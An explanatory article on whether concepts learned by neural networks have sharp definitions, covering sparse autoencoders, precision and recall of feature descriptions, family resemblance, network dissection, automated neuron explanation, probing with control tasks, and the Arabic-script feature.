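# Whether concepts learned by neural networks have sharp definitions

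## What would count as a definition of a learned concept?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers design the steps, but a training procedure sets the numbers used in them, adjusting them gradually until the outputs are mostly right. Researchers who look inside a trained network find values that rise when the input contains something people have words for, such as a curve in an image, Arabic text, the Golden Gate Bridge, or a false statement. People often say that the network has learned the concept. The learned concept may have a sharp definition, as "even number" does, or only a rough central meaning with exceptions. Which of these is true depends partly on how the network computes and partly on what one accepts as a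 definition.

### Neurons, directions and features

The basic component of a network is the neuron. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, divides it into two parts, a weighted sum and an activation function. The neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function f:

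activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the activation is 4. Swapping the inputs gives −2, so the activation is 0. Without a nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

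A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. The neuron "fires" when that number exceeds a stated threshold, often zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it. Current language models are built on a design called the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, gives the formula for one block of neurons in a transformer as W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here h is the list of numbers that the model holds at one position in the text, W₁ is a table with one row of weights per neuron, σ is the nonlinearity, and W₂ converts the neurons' activations back into a list of the original length.

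A list of n activations is also a point in a space of n dimensions, the activation space. A direction in that space assigns a weight to each neuron, say 0.6 to one, 0.8 to another and 0 to the rest. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, which measures how far the input's point lies along the direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Like a neuron, a direction therefore gives a number for every input, and one can set a threshold on it.

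Researchers need directions because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Other neurons come close to the ideal case described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual property, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Researchers therefore use the more general word "feature" for any unit of a representation (a neuron, a direction, or a unit of the kind described below) that they take to stand for one property.

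That is a working definition, and the field has no better one. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures of "cat" and "car". Limiting features to properties that people understand would exclude any that a network discovers before its users do. They leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but admitted that this was slightly circular and did not commit to it. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still leave the mathematical form of a feature open. They require only that its activation predict the presence of a concept and make a causal difference to it, and they add that a concept need not have a natural human description. A feature could therefore follow an exact rule that nobody has words for.

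### The sparse autoencoder

Much of the evidence about learned concepts concerns features that researchers extract with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector x of n numbers and rewrites it as a vector a of d numbers, with d much larger than n and most of the entries zero. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

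a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Each entry of a is the output of an ordinary neuron: shift the input by a constant, take a weighted sum, add a bias, cut off the negatives. The second equation rebuilds the original vector. Every column of W_dec is a direction in the first network's activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the matching entry of a, plus a constant. The columns work like a dictionary, and a records which entries the input uses and how strongly. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

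L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that encourages sparsity, equal to the sum of the activations in a multiplied by a constant λ. A dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions can rebuild the same vector in many ways, most of which use many entries at once, and the penalty favours those that use few. Raising λ reduces the number of active units but makes the reconstruction worse.

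Neither term refers to concepts, so nothing in training guarantees that a unit will fire on, for example, Arabic text. Researchers have to discover what a unit responds to. The hope behind the method comes from the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and activity in one feature shows up faintly in the others.

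A popular variant, the Top-K SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of a, setting the rest to zero. Whether a unit fires in a ReLU SAE depends on its own sum, but a Top-K unit with a positive sum does not fire if k others have larger sums. An exact definition of when it fires would therefore have to mention the other units.

### Bachelors and games

The classical theory of concepts is the oldest account of what a definition should look like. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, analysing a concept on this theory means giving conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for falling under it. In the stock example, being unmarried and being a man are each necessary for being a bachelor, and together they are sufficient.

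The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts* (2005) finds hardly any successful definitions of concepts, and none that is uncontroversial. The best-known failure is "knowledge", which philosophers defined as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963. Dozens of papers later, they have not agreed on a replacement.

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that searching for a definition was often a mistake. His example, in passages reprinted with a commentary in Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, is the word "game". Chess has winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall does not win anything. Patience has no opponent. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing and requires next to no skill. Wittgenstein argued that games are connected by a network of overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family,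 some of whom share a build and others an eye colour, without any one trait being common to them all. He imagines an opponent objecting that games do have something in common, namely the disjunction of all these properties, since each game has at least one of them. Wittgenstein replies that the opponent is "only playing with words".

These passages contain two claims, and only the first could apply to networks. The first is that the members of a category may have no property in common, which could easily be true of the inputs that activate a feature. The second is that nobody has drawn a boundary around "game", though anyone may draw one for a special purpose. This cannot be true of a feature, because its activation on any input is a definite number, and once somebody has fixed a threshold, every possible input falls on one side or the other. A feature therefore always has a boundary, though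 perhaps not one that anyone can state.

### Necessary and sufficient, in numbers

A description of a feature states, in words or symbols, when the feature fires. The description is necessary if the feature fires only where the description holds, and sufficient if the feature fires wherever the description holds. A description that is both necessary and sufficient is a definition in the classical sense.

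Real descriptions are usually not both necessary and sufficient for a feature to fire, and precision and recall measure how far they fall short. Precision is the fraction of inputs activating the feature that fit the description. Recall is the fraction of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. A description with a precision of 1 is necessary, and one with a recall of 1 is sufficient, at least on the inputs tested.

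Suppose researchers run 10,000 passages through a network to test "the passage is about a bridge" as a description of one of its features. The description fits 100 of the passages. The feature fires on 90, and 81 of those are about bridges.

| | Fits the description | Does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Feature is silent | 19 | 9,891 | 9,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

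Precision is 81/90, or 0.90, and recall is 81/100, or 0.81. The description is neither necessary, because 9 passages in the top row are about something else, nor sufficient, because the feature does not activate on 19 of the bridge passages.

Both figures depend on the threshold, and precision also depends heavily on the mix of inputs, so a precision figure means little unless that mix is reported too. Suppose the same 100 bridge passages were mixed with 99,900 others instead of 9,900. If the feature misfired on the others at the same rate as before, it would fire wrongly about 91 times instead of 9, and precision would drop from 0.90 to 0.47. Recall would stay the same, as would the feature and its description.

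Picking out the right description requires both numbers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary neuron that fires only on pets fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

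"Dog" is sufficient without being necessary, since every dog makes the neuron fire but so does the cat. "Animal" is necessary without being sufficient. Someone who checked only precision could not tell "animal" from "pet", and someone who checked only recall could not tell "dog" from "pet". (Readers who turn to the original will find the two names swapped. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's firing as the truth and the description as the prediction, so that what they call recall is precision here.)

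### Exactness is cheap

Every feature has at least one description with perfect precision and recall on all possible inputs, namely "the network's own computation gives a number above the threshold", but this is exact because it restates the question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly note that a step-by-step trace of a whole network's computation on an input always exists and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but is neither concise nor illuminating. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that anyone with the weights and the elementary operations has a complete description of a network, but can explain how it tells a cat from a dog only by pointing at the weights. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) applies this to algorithms,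 arguing that the full list of a network's matrices is a description but explains nothing unless a much more compact one exists.

Another easy way to be exact is to list every passage on which the feature has fired. The list is perfectly accurate for the passages seen so far, but it fails on the first new passage that makes the feature fire.

A useful definition of a feature would be short, use terms people understand, and hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. This standard is hard to meet. It is also hard to state precisely, because how short a description is depends on the vocabulary.

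A feature might fire exactly when an input has at least 10 of 20 listed properties. This condition can be written in one line of arithmetic, and a single neuron can compute it with a weight of 1 on each property and a threshold just under 10. Such conditions are called M-of-N rules and have long been used in attempts to turn networks into rules. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) notes that every M-of-N rule is a simple neuron of this kind.

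If a definition can use only "and" and "or", without counting, the condition that at least 10 of the 20 properties are present becomes a list of 184,756 minimal sufficient combinations, one for each way of choosing 10 properties out of 20. None is redundant, because without it the list would miss the input that has exactly those ten properties. The condition can also be written in the classical form, as 167,960 individually necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. Each requires at least one property to be present from a different set of 11.

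Yet no single property on the original list is necessary, since an input can lack any one of them and still have ten of the other nineteen. Two inputs can both make the feature fire without sharing any listed property, if one has the first ten and the other has the last ten. This is family resemblance as Wittgenstein described it, and it is also a short, exact definition. His objection to defining games by a disjunction of their properties does not refute it. Nobody can classify a new case just by knowing that every game has some property or other, but the rule "at least 10 of these 20" settles every new case, provided that one can tell which of the 20 properties it has.

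That proviso is usually the hard part to satisfy. The "properties" that a neuron counts are mostly the outputs of earlier neurons, which need descriptions of their own, and a short rule doesn't help much if its terms are obscure.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez examined the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity for a real neuron in the first layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They searched for the M-of-N rule with the lowest value of E + βC, where E is the share of inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree, C measures the rule's complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity is penalized. With a small penalty, the search returned a 5-of-13 rule about the incoming pixels, with an error of 0.025%. A mild penalty produced a 3-of-4 rule with an error of 0.043%, and a heavy one produced a single condition with an error of 0.13%. All three rules describe the same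 neuron, and which one counts as its definition depends on the β that the researchers choose. Their C is also based on the length of the rule when written out in "ands" and "ors". By that measure, no M-of-N rule on 20 properties is more complex than the 10-of-20 rule.

### Detection, separation and approximation

The requirement that a description hold on new inputs can also be stricter or looser. Zhang and colleagues make it precise by treating each human concept as a set of points in activation space. They call one or more SAE neurons a unit, and a unit's set contains the points where all its neurons fire. Whether an SAE has learned a concept then depends on how closely the two sets match, and they distinguish three grades of success.

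Detection requires only that the unit fire on every observed instance of the concept, so recall must be 1 but precision can be anything. A unit that fires on every input therefore detects every concept, and the pets neuron detects "dog".

Separation also requires the unit to exclude everything else in the observed data, so its precision must be 1 as well. This rules out the unit that always fires. It also rules out the pets neuron as a dog neuron, because that neuron fires for the cat too.

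Approximation extends the same requirement to regions of activation space where no examples have been observed. It is stronger than separation because a unit can sort every observed point correctly and still be active across large regions that contain none. For example, a feature might fire on every Arabic passage in a collection and on none of the others, which are all in English. It separates Arabic perfectly, but the collection cannot show whether it would also fire on Persian, which uses a version of the same script.

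For a ReLU SAE, each of these grades corresponds to a geometric condition on the concept. A single neuron fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary fits between them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this requires the convex hulls of the two not to meet. (The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains it and has no dents or holes.) A unit that combines several neurons fires on a region with several flat sides, so it requires only that nothing else lies within the concept's own hull. For a unit to approximate the concept to any desired accuracy, the concept itself must be convex, except for a negligible part. No unit can exactly match a ring-shaped concept, or one in two separate pieces, however many neurons it combines. Here too the result depends partly on the vocabulary, because these units combine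 neurons only by "and". If "or" were allowed, two units could cover the two pieces.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on SAEs trained on artificial two-dimensional data, where each concept is a cluster of points. They scored the units by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are (for the bridge feature above it is 0.85). For one concept that no single neuron could isolate, the best neuron had an F1 of 0.41, and four neurons together reached 0.85. Another concept was easy to separate, and one neuron scored perfectly on it. When they added test points from the blank areas between the clusters, the best unit they report for that same concept reached only 0.93. The experiment shows that a perfect fit to the data does not guarantee a perfect fit beyond it, but clusters in a plane are very different from a language model, so it does not show how often the grades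 differ in practice.

The framework also splits the error into contamination, which is what the unit wrongly includes and lowers precision, and the missing part, which is what it wrongly leaves out and lowers recall. Adding the two as shares of all inputs can be misleading. The sum for the bridge feature is 28 in 10,000, which looks very good, but a feature that never fired would score 100 in 10,000, which looks nearly as good. When Zhang and colleagues selected neurons by total error, they sometimes got a unit that missed almost the whole concept, so they recommend F1 or a similar score.

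The framework treats every human concept as a set, with each point definitely in or out, an assumption that would have troubled Wittgenstein. It is nearly harmless for "Arabic text", but "game" and "sarcasm" have no such set until somebody draws a boundary, and two careful people will draw it in different places. When a feature and a description classify cases near that boundary differently, the score goes down, and the cause may be vagueness in the word rather than in the feature.

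## How do researchers find out what a representation responds to?

Researchers use precision and recall to evaluate a description that somebody has already proposed. Most methods of finding a description start from a feature and look for words that fit it. Probing instead starts from a concept and looks for a direction in activation space that tracks it.

### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest method is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, sort them by a feature's activation, and read the top ten or twenty to see what they have in common. This takes little effort, needs no labels and works on any feature, so researchers still use it. For example, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) bases each description on at most five top examples.

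But the top examples can suggest a different concept in every collection of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for BERT, a language model that converts a sentence into 768 numbers, with each number treated as a neuron's activation. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. The top Wikipedia sentences all began with a date, and were about a football stadium, the Battle of Britain and the band Queen. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled a document out of a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat.

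Bolukbasi and colleagues call this the interpretability illusion, and neuron 221 is not unusual. Across four collections, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in 20 of the 25 sets of top examples for neurons, 27 of the 33 sets for randomly chosen directions, and only 4 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special, since random directions show one about as often.

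Apart from annotator error, Bolukbasi and colleagues give two causes, which work together. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, whatever the direction tracks overall. The description "asks what a song means" could perfectly pick out the Quora sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly and still fail on sentences from a novel.

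Top examples also mislead within a single collection, because they include only the strongest cases. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 passages, all about bridges. Its activation is between 0 and 8 on 950 passages about ordinary bridges, and spread evenly between 6 and 10 on 50 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. About 25 passages score above 8, all about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anyone who reads only the top 20 will call the feature a Golden Gate Bridge detector, but that description has a precision of 0.05, compared with 1 for "bridge".

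The top examples also give no information about recall, because they include no inputs on which the feature is inactive. The labels "landmark" and "written in English" fit these examples as well as "bridge" does.

The obvious remedy is to sample more widely. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divided each feature's activations into ten equal intervals and sampled examples at random from each. He cited the illusion as his reason. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sampling across the whole range as typical. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also tests each description on inputs that don't activate the feature. Some of these inputs are random, and others are harder because they activate another feature with a similar direction. The harder inputs would show that "landmark" is too broad a description.

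### Drawing the stimulus

Wider sampling doesn't help when two properties nearly always occur together. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, an image classifier, show clocks. The neuron could be detecting clocks or curves, and few photographs contain a clock without a curve. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) solved this problem by drawing the images themselves, a method borrowed from neuroscience.

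They drew plain curves, varied the orientation and curvature in small steps, and recorded the neuron's activation for each drawing. The best drawings contained no clock, yet they raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Activation fell as the curve turned away from the preferred orientation, and other neurons in the same family responded to those orientations instead. Colour made little difference. The family did not cover some orientations, but when Gorton later trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and repeated the test, some of its features responded to several of the missing ones.

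Cammarata and colleagues also drew angles, to test whether the neuron responds to any shape with the right orientation. Angles activated the neuron when one side lined up with its preferred curve, and activated it most when the whole angle resembled that curve. Rounding off the corner increased the activation further. Straight edges in a narrow band of orientations also activated it somewhat. The neuron therefore responds most strongly to curves, and whether its description should include "edge" or "angle" depends on where one sets the activation threshold.

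Drawings cannot establish what the neuron does on ordinary photographs, so Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But the neuron fires on 11% of inputs, mostly weakly, and most of the images labelled as curves seemed to produce a weak activation or none. Some of the mismatch was labelling error, because closer inspection revealed faint curves in images marked as having none. For this reason, the group did not publish a precision-recall curve. Instead, they weighted each case by how strongly the neuron fires, and by that measure curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of its output.

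So even for one of the most carefully studied neurons in any network, there is strong evidence for "curve" as a central meaning but much weaker evidence for it as a definition. The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature can shift the activation by several standard deviations, a problem nobody would have noticed in photographs. The method tests only the properties researchers think to draw. The group did, however, pass a stricter test in *Curve Circuits* (2021) by building curve neurons by hand whose responses to synthetic curves approximate those of the learned neurons.

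### Measuring overlap with labelled regions

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve detectors, but they spent months. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that examines units in less detail so that it can cover every unit in a network.

It applies to convolutional networks, which compute the same neuron at every position in an image. The result is an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the image the unit responds. Bau and colleagues ran each unit on a collection of images called Broden, in which people had marked the pixels belonging to objects, parts, materials and so on, about 1,200 concepts in all. For each unit they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. They enlarged each map to the size of the image and kept the region M above the threshold. Then they compared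 M with the region L that carries a given label, adding up over the images:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector for it if the IoU is above 0.04.

IoU combines precision and recall through the formula 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. The bridge feature from the earlier table, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.81, has an IoU of 0.74. A unit at the 0.04 cut-off with equal precision and recall has about 0.08 of each, so a "dog detector" at that level misses most dog pixels, and most of the pixels it highlights aren't part of a dog.

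This score can somewhat understate how well the label fits the unit, because the threshold itself limits the score. If a unit highlights 0.5% of all pixels and dogs cover 5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when every highlighted pixel lies on a dog. A low IoU can therefore mean that the label is wrong, or just that the unit responds most strongly to a small part of what the label describes.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the labels, compared with 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37%, compared with 82%. The method can only choose labels from Broden, which had few words for the simple shapes and textures that early layers detect.

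Bau and colleagues used the scores to test whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They randomly rotated the activation space of a layer with 256 units, making each new "unit" a mixture of the old ones. A network can compensate exactly for such a rotation and classify as well as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In BERT, by contrast, random directions had looked just as meaningful as neurons. The networks are very different, and so are the tests. Bau and colleagues required a match with a fixed label across a whole dataset, while the BERT annotators could accept any pattern they noticed in ten sentences.

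### Formulas instead of single words

A single label may be too crude to describe what a neuron responds to. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the thresholding and the IoU but searched for formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. Because there are too many formulas to try them all, the search starts with the best single labels, extends them one concept at a time, and keeps the ten best formulas at each step.

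For example, dissection labels one of their units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula with three concepts reaches 0.12. The best formula with ten concepts includes pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, excludes football fields and railings, and reaches 0.17. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, which the one-word label doesn't suggest.

In the last convolutional layer of the image classifier, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. That is a 68% relative gain, but an IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.18. In a second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, scores were still rising beyond thirty concepts. If these formulas are the only definitions available, even the long ones fit poorly, though somewhat better than the short ones.

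A better search for formulas would raise the overlap only slightly. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) give an algorithm that provably finds the best formula of a given length, under the usual restrictions on its form. In the same type of image classifier, the older search had missed the best formula for 9% of units, and for those units the mean intersection over union (IoU) rose only from 0.073 to 0.077. They also note that their estimate of the best attainable overlap would rise to 1 if formulas could be any length, so overlap alone is no reason to prefer a long formula.

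The vocabulary is a more likely cause. Mu and Andreas found a unit that detects vertical rails, but the dataset has no label for those, so the search produced the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". When they inspected 128 units by hand, 28 were like this, with a coherent meaning that the words in the formula obscured. Another 40 fired for at least some things that seemed unrelated. The formulas also can't express counts, so a neuron that fires when any 10 of 20 properties are present would score badly despite having a short, exact rule.

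A formula can also contain conditions that the dataset has no images to test. In one of La Rosa and Gilpin's examples, the older search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This implies that a ball pit in a dining room would not activate the unit, but the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms. "(Flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" has the same IoU and implies that it would. Searching the same images further cannot show which formula is correct.

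For the image classifiers, the formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, so they have the same bias towards the strongest cases. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. By their count, which they admit is subjective, about 85% of units responded to unrelated things at some level of activation, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found among the top activations.

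The lowest range had the highest IoU, averaging 0.27, but the least informative formulas. These were typically lists of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey", and untrained networks produced the same sort of formula. The 85% figure may therefore include weak activity that doesn't represent anything.

### Language models as interpreters

Networks for text have no pixels to outline, and they have far too many neurons for people to inspect. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises the procedure. GPT-4 received the 20 passages out of 50,000 that activated a neuron most, together with the activations, and wrote a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the explanation and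 some test passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word). The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 means the predictions are no use.

OpenAI did this work and released explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of them, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and scores were even lower for larger models. A low score could mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 missed it, or that the simulator misapplied a good one. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans, so they certainly account for some of the low scores.

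A high score doesn't make an explanation a definition either. The scores measure correlation, so an explanation can score well by predicting the large activations correctly. Many of the scores also came from tests that mixed the passages that activated a neuron most strongly with random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated the best-scoring explanations as yes-or-no predictions and found them far from exact.

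The methods have changed since these results were published. Researchers now apply them mostly to features from sparse autoencoders, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) did so for millions of them. Scoring has also become much cheaper. In detection scoring, a model only has to judge from the description whether the feature fires on a passage, without simulating an activation for every token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that this change and the use of open models together cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

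Some newer methods also allow several descriptions per feature, as in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) and NeuronScope, from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026). NeuronScope starts with a broad explanation that includes every plausible cue. One language model splits it into single conditions, and a clustering step groups those with similar meanings. Another model then rewrites each group's explanation up to five times, guided by how well each version predicts the neuron's activations.

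On three open models, Liu and colleagues found averages of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the layer, and correlations of 0.39 to 0.66. The rewriting contributed 0.05 to 0.10 of the correlation. These figures aren't comparable with those of Bills and colleagues, because the models, the simulator and the choice of neurons differ. Liu and colleagues took the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. They still build their explanations from strongly activating text.

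The number of meanings can also be misleading. For one neuron, an older method had given the single description "names of certain US cities", most of them with a university. NeuronScope returned three: the name "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so these are closer to one meaning described with three degrees of breadth than to three separate meanings. The neuron's boundary lies somewhere among them, but the list doesn't show where.

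Other recent methods test a description by creating new inputs from it, much as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves. *SAEExplainer* (2026) measures whether a language model, given the explanation, can write text that activates the feature. MAIA, an automated system for image models that Atkinson and Feucht describe, generates and edits pictures, measures the activations, and uses the results to choose its next experiment. These tests give evidence about whether fitting the description is enough to activate the feature, which a set of activating examples cannot show. However, a model asked to write about bridges will probably write about typical ones, so the description "bridges" can still pass even if the feature doesn't respond to unusual bridges.

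### Probes and control tasks

To build a probe, researchers choose a concept, collect inputs with and without it, and record the network's activations on each. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations and test it on new inputs. The simplest probe, a linear one, takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold, so training it means finding a direction. High accuracy shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the labels.

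A probe's success doesn't show that the network had organised the information that way, because the probe might have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a fixed random tag from the same set of 45, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

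A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Accuracy on the real task alone would have made the two look equally good. On a harder task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, the larger probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). According to a survey by Barez and colleagues, low selectivity means that one cannot tell what the probe has exploited. It doesn't prove that the property is missing from the representation.

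Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to read there, which helps a probe that memorises.

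*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. The control task gives a word the same tag every time, although a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, so it may be a poor stand-in for a real linguistic task.

Researchers have since adapted the controls to the shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's reasoning will succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control removes that advantage by shuffling the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes still beat it. This rules out position as the whole explanation, but not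 other properties that correlate with success.

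## How closely do the best descriptions fit?

A description's precision and recall are easiest to measure when a computer can recognise the concept by a simple rule, without human labels or a second language model.

### A feature for Arabic script

Arabic script can be defined precisely because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, keeps Arabic letters in their own blocks. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early demonstration of sparse autoencoders. They trained an autoencoder with 4,096 units on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One unit responds to text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so "Arabic script" describes it better than "Arabic".

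To test that description, they built a stand-in for it that a computer can calculate. For a string s that ends at a given token, the score is

score(s) = log( P(s | Arabic) / P(s) )

where P(s) is the string's probability in the data as a whole and P(s | Arabic) is its probability in Arabic-script text. By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) equals P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic). P(s) therefore cancels, and the score is just the log of P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string comes from an Arabic block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ if any does not. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so with natural logarithms an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string about −16.4. (Some tokens hold only a fragment of a character. For these, they estimated the probability from how often the fragment turns up in Arabic script.) A feature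 may also respond to the text before a token, so they scored several strings ending there and kept the highest score.

By this measure, 81% of the tokens that activate the feature are in Arabic script. This precision is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the data. Because the script is so rare, an overall precision of 81% means that the feature activates on at most about 3 in every 10,000 tokens not in Arabic script.

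Recall is lower, and the misses follow a pattern. In a random sample of text, the feature did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the". A different Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places. The language model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. A closer description would be "Arabic script, except for some prefixes and the first parts of split characters", which is less elegant but still fairly short.

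Bricken and colleagues summarised the fit in both directions by correlating the feature with the stand-in, and did the same for three other features.

| Feature | Correlation | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | The stand-in misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover some of the tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature may cover the first parts of split characters |
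| Base64 (binary data written as text) | 0.38 | The stand-in also accepts hexadecimal codes, which have their own feature |

For DNA and base64, much of the mismatch is due to the stand-in rather than the feature. When Bricken and colleagues sampled cases where the DNA feature and its stand-in disagreed, the feature had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. It also fired on the characters that introduce a sequence, which aren't DNA but predict that DNA comes next. An exact, computable rule may therefore define a slightly different concept from the one the feature represents.

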